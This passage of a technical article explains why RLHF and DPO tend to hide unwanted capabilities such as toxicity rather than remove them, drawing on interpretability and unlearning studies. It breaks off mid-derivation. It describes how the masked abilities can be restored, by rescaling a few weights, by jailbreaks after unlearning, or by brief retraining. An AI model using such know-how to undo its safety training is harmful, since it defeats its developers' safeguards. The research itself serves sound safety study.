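# Why gradient-based preference optimisation tends to suppress capabilities rather than delete them

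## What preference optimisation changes, and what suppression and deletion mean

Preference optimisation trains a language model to make the responses people prefer more likely than the ones they reject. Developers use it to make chatbots helpful and polite, and to stop them from abusing users or assisting with crimes. The unwanted behaviour usually becomes rare, but researchers who examine the trained network's internals, or train it a little further, keep finding that the old behaviour is easy to recover. In a study of toxic language in a small model, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the model's earlier capabilities were "not removed, but rather bypassed". Weighing the four main explanations for this requires knowing what the training computes, which parts of a network it alters, and what would count as evidence that a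 capability has gone.

### From raw text to preferences

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which number in the billions in large models. Pretraining sets these weights by having the network predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The pretrained model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a large pretrained model continuing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and calendar trivia. Pretraining also teaches the model whatever else is on the web, including insults and dangerous instructions.

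Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the examples are now questions with good answers, so it picks up the habit of answering. SFT only provides examples to imitate. Preference optimisation adds comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, which also teach the model what to avoid. A person may choose the better response, but in most of the popular open datasets another language model does.

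InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and 31,000 prompts for the final stage. Later recipes are larger. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert thinks a small amount of such training mostly draws out abilities the pretrained model already has, but that this is less true where laboratories spend heavily on reinforcement learning. Much of the evidence about suppression comes from small models and short training runs, so it too may apply less well to heavier training.

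### The two objectives

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score, higher for the kind of response people chose. The language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, then generates responses of its own, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The objective is

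$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here x is a prompt from the dataset D, y is a response sampled from the policy π, r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and 𝔼 stands for an average. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the language model as it was when preference optimisation began. The last term is the KL penalty. Its size depends on β, a number the developers choose, and on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from the reference model's:

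$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and it is much smaller for a policy that drops a fairly rare behaviour than for one that always shows it. Suppose the reference model gives an insulting reply one time in ten. A policy that never insults, but keeps its other replies in the same proportions, has a divergence of −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. A policy that always insults, with its insults in the same proportions as before, has a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3. The formula depends only on response probabilities, so two networks with very different weights incur the same penalty if those probabilities match.

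Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. Each training item is a prompt x with a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma(u)\right],\qquad u=\beta\,\big(s(y_c)-s(y_r)\big),\qquad s(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

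where π_θ is the policy with weights θ, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The logarithm s(y) measures how much likelier a response y has become than it was under the reference model. The loss falls as the chosen response pulls ahead of the rejected one on that measure. Lambert derives the gradient, the direction in which the loss climbs fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)\right]$$

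The factor σ(−u) scales each pair's gradient. It starts at one half because the policy and the reference model are initially identical, so u is zero. With β at 0.1, a difference of 30 between s(y_c) and s(y_r) reduces it to about 0.05, so a pair that the model already separates well barely changes the weights. Because the loss depends only on this difference, DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, the rejected one by more. The freed probability can go to responses that nobody compared.

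### What a gradient step does to a weight

Both methods change the network by gradient steps. For each weight, the software computes how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone increased slightly, then moves the weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, scales that distance. The calculation uses only the current batch of examples. If a weight makes no difference to the loss on those examples, its gradient is zero and they don't change it, whatever knowledge it helps to store.

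Many models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step to roughly the learning rate η, whether its gradient is large or small. How far a weight moves then depends on whether its gradient keeps the same sign. If it does, the weight moves about ηt in t steps, compared with about η√t if the sign changes at random, as it does when the gradient reflects only which examples landed in each batch. After 10,000 steps, the first distance is a hundred times the second.

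### Where a behaviour sits in a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer maintains a long list of numbers, or vector, called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a shared communication channel in which every layer reads the vector, computes an update and adds that update to the vector. The updates come from attention, which moves information between token positions, and from feed-forward blocks, which transform the vector at each position separately. Much of a model's factual recall seems to happen in the feed-forward blocks.

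A feed-forward block is easier to follow as a memory, a reading that goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out constant terms, its output for a residual-stream vector **x** is

$$\mathrm{FF}(\mathbf{x})=\sum_i \phi(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Each **k**_i is a key. The product **x**·**k**_i is large when the incoming vector matches the key's pattern, and the activation function φ turns poor matches into zero or nearly zero. Each **v**_i is a value vector, which the block adds to the residual stream in proportion to the match. This makes some words more likely and others less likely. Geva and colleagues found that keys correlate with patterns in the training text. GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019 used in several of the toxicity studies, has 24 layers with 4,096 key-value pairs in each.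 Newer models mostly use a gated block with three weight matrices instead of two, but *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers commonly think of these as key-value memories too.

In this picture, a value vector that promotes insults may stop affecting the output because training has rewritten it. The vector may also be intact but have a key that no longer fires, either because the key has changed or because the residual stream now reaches it in a slightly different place. A gate is any part of the network that, like the key, controls whether a stored computation affects the output. An offset is a roughly constant shift in the internal activations, learned in fine-tuning. A single offset can move the residual stream away from many keys at once. Someone reading only the model's replies could not tell whether the vector had been rewritten or its key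 had stopped firing.

### A scale from suppression to deletion

A capability is what someone can get a model to do, whether or not the model does it by default. Suppression makes a behaviour rare but leaves the computation behind it in place, so the behaviour is easy to restore. Deletion removes the computation, so restoring the behaviour takes about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it. These are the ends of a scale, and the effort needed to restore the behaviour determines where a given case falls.

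Stricter definitions come from research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular data or knowledge from a trained model. *Position* (2026) uses the word "unlearning" only for methods that produce a model close to one retrained without the data in question. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, consider a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Removal is complete if, apart from random variation, the weights after unlearning would be the same whichever year was correct. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, meaning that the weights after the unlearning process U share no information with the answer Y. This standard is clear for isolated facts but hard to apply to a skill such as insulting people, which has no alternative answer to swap in. For skills, the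 effort needed to restore them is a more usable measure.

### Three tests and what they can miss

Probing examines activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a text. A researcher trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict a property of the text from them, such as whether it is toxic. If a simple probe succeeds, the information is present. But Barez and colleagues warn that later layers may never use it, or that the probe may have picked up something merely correlated with the property. They recommend comparing the probe with one trained on random labels, then altering the activations to see whether the output changes. For a behaviour such as toxicity, a model that can recognise an insult also may not be able to produce one.

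A failed probe doesn't prove deletion either. Deeb and Roger point to models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that perturbs activations on harmful prompts. Probes perform poorly on these models, but jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's training) still extract the knowledge.

Another test is to make a small change and see whether the behaviour comes back. In *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a study of small networks, a suppressed feature remained readable behind an activation threshold, and restoring one bias (a constant added before the activation function) partly exposed it. The researchers took the old bias from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the network, which someone attacking a finished model may not have. They also found that the same repair could fail when the network's internal representation had been free to adapt, so a failed repair may mean only that the wrong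 part was changed.

Deeb and Roger designed a retraining test that rules out reteaching. They applied unlearning methods to sets of mutually independent facts, mainly in a model with 8 billion parameters, then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Learning the 628 doesn't help a model guess the 157, so any knowledge of the 157 that returned must have remained in the weights after unlearning. For facts from pretraining, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with every method they tried, provided the unlearning had left other abilities largely intact.

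When the restoring change does contain examples of the behaviour, its small size does not prove that the behaviour was merely suppressed. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models while withholding the training signal for one skill, replying legally to check. In models with 64 million parameters, changing the weights by 1.5% of their overall size brought the probability of a legal reply to around 0.6. These models had no suppressed skill to uncover, but they had learned enough about chess in general to acquire the skill with a small change.

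The remaining test compares relearning speeds, which applies the definition of deletion directly. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran it with an unusually good control. They pretrained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the difference was close to zero. When they then trained both models on Korean text for 500 steps, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A randomly initialised network that had learned to copy the same oracle learned Korean at about the oracle's pace. Matching outputs almost perfectly therefore did not remove what the weights held about Korean, and any objective that depends only on outputs can fail in the same way.

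Relearning speed can mislead in both directions. Some methods make a model resistant to further training, which slows relearning without deleting anything. The larger difficulty is choosing a baseline, because for most large models there is no copy that lacks only the capability in question. A randomly initialised network is a poor substitute because it can make a capability that never existed look suppressed. Marosi and Antal's chess models, which had never had the skill, learned it with less than 1% of the training text that a network starting from scratch needed, or 3 to 7.5% counting a warm-up phase. The fair comparison is with a model of equal general ability. The never-taught chess models needed 5 to 20 times as much text as models that had once had the skill and lost it, which is a smaller but real difference.

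### Two questions that are easy to confuse

When a capability survives training, we need to explain both why training did not push towards deleting it and why changing so many weights did not destroy it by accident. These are separate questions, because accidental damage could destroy a capability that training was not pushing to remove, and a capability could survive a push towards removal that was too weak or ended too soon.

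In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for keeping the questions separate. They pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The dropped rules' share of the output soon fell from one half to nearly zero, but the models' internal representations of those rules stayed intact for orders of magnitude more steps before decaying.

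Changing the learning rate, η, showed that the two declines have different causes. The time until the behaviour disappeared was proportional to 1/η, as expected from a steady push. The time until the representations decayed was proportional to 1/η², as expected from accumulated random steps. The researchers also altered the loss so that it no longer pushed on rules the model had already suppressed, and the representations decayed on the same schedule as before. Luo and colleagues infer that the average gradient neither damages nor protects the representations of dropped rules, and that noise eventually wears them away. A model they pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone behaved similarly. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but until about step 100 it recovered the language immediately when French text returned.

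All of this was supervised fine-tuning, mostly in small models, so it does not establish how long a capability lasts under preference optimisation. It does make an absent force and an absent accident look like separate facts, and the four explanations divide along that line:

- The KL penalty holds the model near its starting point. This is an answer to why training does not destroy the capability by accident.
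- The weight changes are too small, or confined to too few directions, to erase much. This also concerns accidental destruction, and it could hold with or without a penalty.
- Gradients switch stored knowledge off more readily than they rewrite it. This mainly explains the missing force, since the push on a stored value fades once its gate has closed, but a closed gate may also shield the value from accidental damage.
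- Nothing in training rewards the removal of a computation that no longer shows in the outputs. This explains the missing force and gives no reason why the computation should escape accidental damage.

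## What a preference-trained network looks like inside: the toxicity studies

Researchers have traced toxic language further into a network than any other unwanted behaviour, from the replies down to individual weights. Most of this work builds on Lee and colleagues' 2024 experiment with GPT-2 medium. Later studies agree that DPO leaves the components that produce toxic text almost unchanged, but they have revised the explanation of why the model stops producing it.

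### Finding toxicity in the weights

Lee and colleagues first looked for a direction in the residual stream associated with toxic text. They passed 561,808 labelled online comments through GPT-2 medium, averaged the final-layer residual stream over each comment, and trained a linear probe on 90% of the results. The probe is a single vector **w**, and the larger its dot product with the averaged stream, the more likely the comment is to be toxic. The probe classified 94% of the remaining comments correctly.

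They then searched the model's 98,304 value vectors for those with the highest cosine similarity to **w**. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The closest matches promoted swear words, sexual terms and insults such as "idiots" and "hypocritical". Researchers call each key-value pair a neuron and the number φ(**x**·**k**_i) its activation, so a toxic neuron is one whose value vector points in a similar direction to **w**.

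To check that these vectors help produce toxic text, Lee and colleagues also intervened as the model responded to 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extreme replies. They scored the replies with Perspective API, which estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. The unmodified model averaged 0.453, and subtracting a single toxic value vector from the final layer lowered the average to 0.305.

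The DPO training set had 24,576 preference pairs, with sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. The chosen response was GPT-2's most likely continuation. The rejected response also came from GPT-2, but with a separate method steering its activations towards the toxic probe. The loss on held-out pairs stopped improving after only about 6,000 training pairs. Toxicity fell to 0.208, and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

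### How small shifts add up to an offset

The weights had hardly moved: throughout the network, their cosine similarity with their old values was above 0.99, which allows a rotation of at most about eight degrees. The toxic neurons' keys and value vectors were also this close to their old values, but the neurons' activations had dropped. Since the keys were essentially the same, the drop had to come from a change in the residual stream that reached them.

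Write **x** for the stream that reaches a toxic neuron before DPO and **x** + **δ** for the stream afterwards. The match with the key **k** becomes

$$(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta})\cdot\mathbf{k}=\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}+\boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\mathbf{k}$$

If **δ**·**k** is negative enough, the neuron no longer fires. Lee and colleagues plotted the streams at layer 19, which contains one of the most toxic neurons, and found that the shift was consistent from prompt to prompt, so they call **δ** an offset.

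They traced the offset to value vectors in earlier layers. If training changes the value vector **v**_i of a neuron with activation m_i by Δ**v**_i, the stream changes by m_iΔ**v**_i. To the researchers' surprise, most of the value vectors in the layers just before layer 19 had moved in the opposite direction to the offset.

GPT-2's activation function, GELU, explains this. Most neurons are inactive at any moment, and GELU gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative activation instead of zero. Multiplying Δ**v**_i by a negative number reverses it, so a value vector that has moved against the offset adds to it. With invented numbers, an activation of −0.05 times a shift of −0.002 along the offset gives +0.0001, and 50,000 such neurons add up to 5.

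The reversal is what gradient descent should produce. Let **g** be the gradient of the loss with respect to the block's output at some token. The output contains m_i**v**_i, so the gradient for **v**_i is m_i**g**, and a plain gradient step with learning rate η gives

$$\Delta\mathbf{v}_i=-\eta\,m_i\,\mathbf{g},\qquad m_i\,\Delta\mathbf{v}_i=-\eta\,m_i^2\,\mathbf{g}$$

Because m_i is squared, the contribution to the stream points along −**g**, the direction that lowers the loss, whether the activation is positive or negative. Only a neuron with an activation of exactly zero contributes nothing. The older activation function ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, so a network built with it could not have used its inactive neurons in this way.

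The resulting change is spread thinly over many layers, unlike the late-layer "wrappers" that other researchers found after fine-tuning on synthetic tasks. Lee and colleagues conjecture that the KL penalty is responsible. Strongly rescaling a very small share of the trained model's weights brought toxicity back to 0.458. This involved no further training and no toxic examples, so the ability to produce toxic text must still have been in the network.

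### How much the toxic neurons explain

If DPO worked mainly by silencing toxic neurons, silencing them by hand in the original model should lower toxicity about as much. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested this in GPT-2 medium. Setting the activations of the 200 most toxic neurons to zero lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.405, but zeroing 1,000 lowered it only to 0.436. The larger intervention did worse because many toxic neurons have slightly negative activations, which subtract a little toxicity from the residual stream, and zeroing them removes that effect. Zeroing 2,000 toxic neurons with only positive activations lowered the score to 0.319, compared with 0.208 for DPO, and raised perplexity to 29.

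To find the rest of the effect, they calculated how much less each neuron contributed to the toxic direction after DPO:

$$\Delta_i=\left(m_i^{\text{before}}\,\mathbf{v}_i^{\text{before}}-m_i^{\text{after}}\,\mathbf{v}_i^{\text{after}}\right)\cdot\frac{\mathbf{w}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}$$

Weaker positive activations in toxic neurons accounted for 31.8% of the reduction. Anti-toxic neurons, whose value vectors point away from the probe, add toxicity when their activations are negative. DPO moved those negative activations closer to zero, which accounted for a further 37.3%. The remaining 30.9% came from pushing the stream away from toxicity, as toxic neurons' activations became more negative and anti-toxic neurons' positive activations became stronger.

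The 31.8% is the silenced toxic neurons' share of the gross reduction in toxicity. Over 40% of the neurons added toxicity instead, and these increases cancel all but 7.2 of the 48.0 units of reduction, as measured by the formula. The silenced toxic neurons' share of the 48.0 is therefore about twice the net effect. They have a larger role in a more direct test, called activation patching, in which Yang and colleagues copied these neurons' post-DPO activations into the original model. Toxicity fell to 0.335, nearly half of the drop that DPO achieved. Patching only the strengthened anti-toxic neurons had no effect (0.455), although adding them to the other groups lowered the score from 0.193 to 0.114. Silencing toxic neurons is clearly not the whole mechanism in GPT-2, but 31.8% may understate its contribution.

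Yang and colleagues also questioned whether the return to 0.458 shows how DPO lowered toxicity. The rescaling made the toxic neurons far more influential than they had been before DPO, which would probably raise toxicity however DPO had lowered it. This is a fair objection about the mechanism, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that the toxic value vectors still work.

### The same test in larger models

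*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025), by the same researchers and the original study's lead author, repeated the analysis in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B as well as GPT-2 medium. The researchers trained all four models with DPO on the original preference pairs and scored toxicity with a different classifier, Detoxify, so GPT-2's starting score was now 0.545. The value vectors again had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their values before DPO.

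The toxic neurons mattered much less in most of the newer models. Patching the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and 16.5% in Mistral, but only about 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. The rest came from small changes throughout the feed-forward blocks. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons whose contribution to toxicity had fallen into four groups, by the direction of the value vector and the sign of the activation before DPO:

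| Value vector | Activation before DPO | Change under DPO | Share of these neurons, GPT-2 medium | Share, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Positive | Falls towards zero | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Toxic | Negative | Becomes more negative | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Anti-toxic | Positive | Becomes more positive | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Anti-toxic | Negative | Rises towards zero | 50.9% | 25.5% |

The original account covered only the neurons in the top row. GPT-2's shares are uneven because 87% of its neurons have negative activations on average, compared with about half in the other three models. Those models use gated blocks, in which a neuron's activation is the product of φ(**k**·**x**) and **w**_i·**x**, where **w**_i is a second set of weights for each neuron. The second term can be positive or negative, which by itself would make about half of the activations negative. Lee and colleagues' point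 about slightly negative inactive neurons is therefore partly specific to GPT-2. The broader point, that neurons with small activations of either sign can contribute, also applies to the other models.

Patching all four groups into the original models lowered toxicity further than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as far in Llama and Gemma. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had picked only neurons that moved in the helpful direction. A second experiment avoided this problem by using no information from the DPO-trained model. The researchers took the 55% of neurons in each group that ranked highest by alignment with the probe, then lowered the activations of the toxic neurons by 1% and raised those of the anti-toxic ones by 1%. In Llama, these small changes to many neurons were enough to lower toxicity from 0.496 to 0.241, the same score as DPO, though the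 replies matched reference text somewhat less well.

DPO's own effects were less orderly. Between 52% and 58% of neurons, depending on the model, contributed less toxicity afterwards, and the others contributed more. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation across all neurons between the change in a neuron's activation and its alignment with the probe, and they describe the shifts as largely random. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues found more structure at the extremes in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026). They compared the 2,000 neurons most aligned with a toxic direction, the 2,000 pointing most strongly away from it, and 2,000 neutral ones. DPO changed the first two sets most and hardly changed the neutral neurons. The findings are compatible, since a correlation over every neuron can miss a pattern confined to a few thousand.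 On a sample toxic text in GPT-2 small, Sepahvand and colleagues also found that DPO made small changes to the residual stream, spread over many tokens and layers.

None of this rules out an offset. Every key in a layer reads the same residual stream, so one shift in the stream would change activations throughout the later layers, some helpfully and some unhelpfully. The correction undermines the idea that the offset works mainly by switching off a few toxic neurons. It also changes what we would expect to undo the training. Yang and colleagues infer that the harmful abilities are "merely thinly masked" and that small disruptions anywhere in the network might bring them back. They did not test that prediction, but it follows naturally from an effect that is the small net result of many opposing changes.

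### Political opinions and general preferences

Political partisanship is harder than toxicity to identify from individual words. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B with Instruct, Meta's chat version. On 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, a probe at layer 18 of Instruct separated Republicans from Democrats well. Tam then gave both models 84 unfinished sentences, many of them political, and measured where their activations fell along the partisan direction. The scores spanned a range of 1.75 in the pretrained model and 0.40 in Instruct. Asked to continue a sentence about what the Heritage Foundation promotes, the pretrained model wrote in the conservative think tank's own voice, while Instruct listed its positions as an outside observer would.

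Tam next used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks an activation vector into a few features drawn from a large dictionary. Five of its 32,768 features corresponded to recognisable partisan talking points, such as attacks on President Biden. These were occasionally active in the pretrained model, but in Instruct all five were zero on all 84 prompts. When Tam added partisan features to the activations during text generation, the pretrained model produced partisan text on political prompts, while Instruct still produced balanced text. Tam concludes that training cut the causal path from partisan knowledge to output but left the knowledge in place.

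There is good evidence that partisan information survives in Instruct, because the probe can read it there. The evidence for a severed path is weaker, because this type of autoencoder keeps only the 64 strongest features for each input and sets the others to zero, so a feature that had merely weakened could also read as zero. Tam observes that the added features moved the partisan score equally in both models, but they would do so in any two networks, because adding a fixed vector always shifts the score by the same amount. In Tam's earlier work, pushing Instruct's activations along the whole partisan direction changed what it wrote and sometimes reversed its stance, so the path can still carry a strong enough signal and has been weakened rather than cut. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of preference optimisation, because Meta's training combined SFT, DPO and rejection sampling,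 in which developers keep only a model's best responses for further training.

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six preference methods to three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using general preference data instead of examples of one unwanted behaviour. They fitted a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary shared between two models, to find which features each trained model had in common with its starting point. Every method preserved most of the original features. DPO tended to rotate them, so that the same feature pointed in a somewhat different direction. ORPO, which combines imitation of the chosen response with a penalty on the rejected one, weakened many of them. PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, left them largely unchanged.

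The effects also depended on the model. ORPO sharply reduced the activation of a feature the researchers were tracking in Llama and Qwen, but not in SmolLM. It also cut Llama's average score on a test of conversation and reasoning from 6.3 to 2.1. Preference optimisation can therefore do much more than thinly mask a behaviour, although in Llama it caused general harm rather than a clean deletion.

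Two features of the design made preservation more likely. The starting models had already been through instruction training, so the experiment measured a second round. Sinha and colleagues also trained only small matrices added to the attention layers, so the feed-forward value vectors, where the toxicity studies found the surviving machinery, could not change.

### How far the results carry

The best-supported finding is that DPO on the toxicity pairs barely changes the value vectors. This held in four models from three generations of design, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The mechanism that reduces toxicity varies more between models. Toxic neurons explain a fair part of the reduction in GPT-2 and almost none in Llama. Mistral is nearly as large as Llama, but its result falls between the two, which suggests that size alone does not explain the difference. None of these studies examined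 the much larger models that companies deploy.

The training was also light. Lee and colleagues' run converged after about 6,000 pairs, whereas OpenAI collected comparisons on 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT. The chosen responses in the toxicity pairs were what GPT-2 would most likely have written anyway, so the model mainly had to learn to make certain continuations less probable. Yang and colleagues tuned the settings in the four-model study to preserve each model's language quality, which favours small changes. Heavier training, or training towards responses unlike the model's own, might alter the pretrained mechanisms more.

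Toxicity is easier to study than most behaviours because much of it depends on particular words. A single value vector can promote a swear word, and a single probe can find it. But treating toxicity as one direction is a simplification. When Yang and colleagues split GPT-2's toxic direction into three, roughly for curses, milder insults and sexual terms, about three quarters of the value vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one and away from it on another. Explaining how to make a weapon, or deceiving someone over a long conversation, requires knowledge and planning that no short list of words can identify. Such abilities may survive preference optimisation just as well, since they share much of their machinery with harmless tasks, but finding that machinery and checking that it is intact would be much harder.

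## The view that the KL penalty holds the model in place

The KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, so a natural explanation for surviving capabilities is that removing them would incur too large a penalty. Researchers often describe the penalty in these terms. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) gives it two purposes, stopping the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model and "preserving prior knowledge from the reference policy". The best argument for this view is based on the policy that would maximise the penalised objective. That policy would almost never give an unwanted response, but the relative probabilities of unwanted responses would be the same as in the reference model.

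### The policy that maximises the objective

For a single prompt, which we can leave out of the notation, the RLHF objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Now multiply each response's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), and divide by the total, Z, so that the results sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

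Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this for the reward in the objective, π_ref cancels and

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Z does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the unique optimum, and any other policy scores lower by β times its divergence from π\*. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

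An exponential is never zero, so with finite rewards every response that the reference model could give keeps some probability. The formula also fixes how any two responses compare:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is one and the two responses keep the ratio they had in the reference model.

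### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for something the developers want the model to refuse. The reference model refuses with probability 0.70, gives answer A with probability 0.20 and answer B with probability 0.10. The reward model scores a refusal one point higher than either answer, and β is 0.1. Each answer's probability is then multiplied by exp(−10), or about 0.000045, before division by Z.

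| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward/β) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 99.998% |
| Answer A | 0.20 | −1 | 0.0000091 | 0.0013% |
| Answer B | 0.10 | −1 | 0.0000045 | 0.00065% |

The two answers together now appear about once in 51,000 replies, but A is still twice as likely as B.

For one prompt and two answers, a network could store that ratio as a single number. But real answers are long, and each can be worded in an enormous number of ways, each with its own probability under the reference model. If every wording has the same reward, the optimal policy must reproduce all of those relative probabilities. If someone forces the reply to begin with the opening words of answer A, the optimal policy chooses among continuations with equal rewards exactly as the reference model would, because the exponential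 cancels. It is hard to see how a network could do this across many prompts without the knowledge behind the answers.

A forced opening does not guarantee an answer, because the reply can still turn into a refusal. If the reference model would switch to a refusal once in a thousand times, and the reward model scores this as highly as an immediate refusal, the optimal policy switches about 96% of the time. In the other 4% it answers as the reference model would have. Real reward models also don't score all answers equally, and a difference of 0.1 in A's favour would change the ratio from 2 to 1 to about 5.4 to 1. The optimal policy would still be a reweighted version of the reference model, and so would require the same knowledge.

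### From output probabilities to weights

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a Bayesian update. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence about what people want, and the optimal policy is the posterior. Training with the penalty revises an existing distribution and leaves unchanged whatever the reward does not affect. Without it, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, an outcome they call distribution collapse.

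Korbak and colleagues also separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. One method, filtering, requires no training. In the worked example, a developer could sample repeatedly from the untouched reference model, keep every refusal, keep each answer with probability exp(−10), and discard the rest. The kept replies would follow π\* exactly. Reaching the optimum therefore doesn't require the network to lose anything. But Korbak and colleagues discuss output probabilities, not weights, and they warn that a trained network may not be able to represent the target exactly.

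Lee and colleagues conjecture that the KL penalty also explains why DPO's changes to GPT-2's weights were small and scattered. They reason that the penalty "discourages each weight from shifting too drastically", whereas the kind of fine-tuning that produced late-layer wrappers usually has no such penalty. This contrast is only suggestive, because the wrapper study also used different tasks and a loss that differed in other ways, and Lee and colleagues did not train a version without the penalty.

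No weight appears in the penalty itself, but there is an indirect connection. For a small change Δθ in the weights,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\theta+\Delta\theta}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the response probabilities react to each combination of weight changes. The penalty discourages changes that affect the outputs on training prompts, and changes that do not affect those outputs are free. A value vector whose neuron has an activation of zero throughout training could change completely without raising the penalty. This limits Lee and colleagues' conjecture to the weights that are in use. In the Korean distillation experiment, a penalty computed from the outputs would have been nearly the same for the bilingual model and the English-only one, despite the difference in what their weights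 held.

### How DPO inherits the penalty

DPO has no separate penalty term, but it is derived from the same optimum. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

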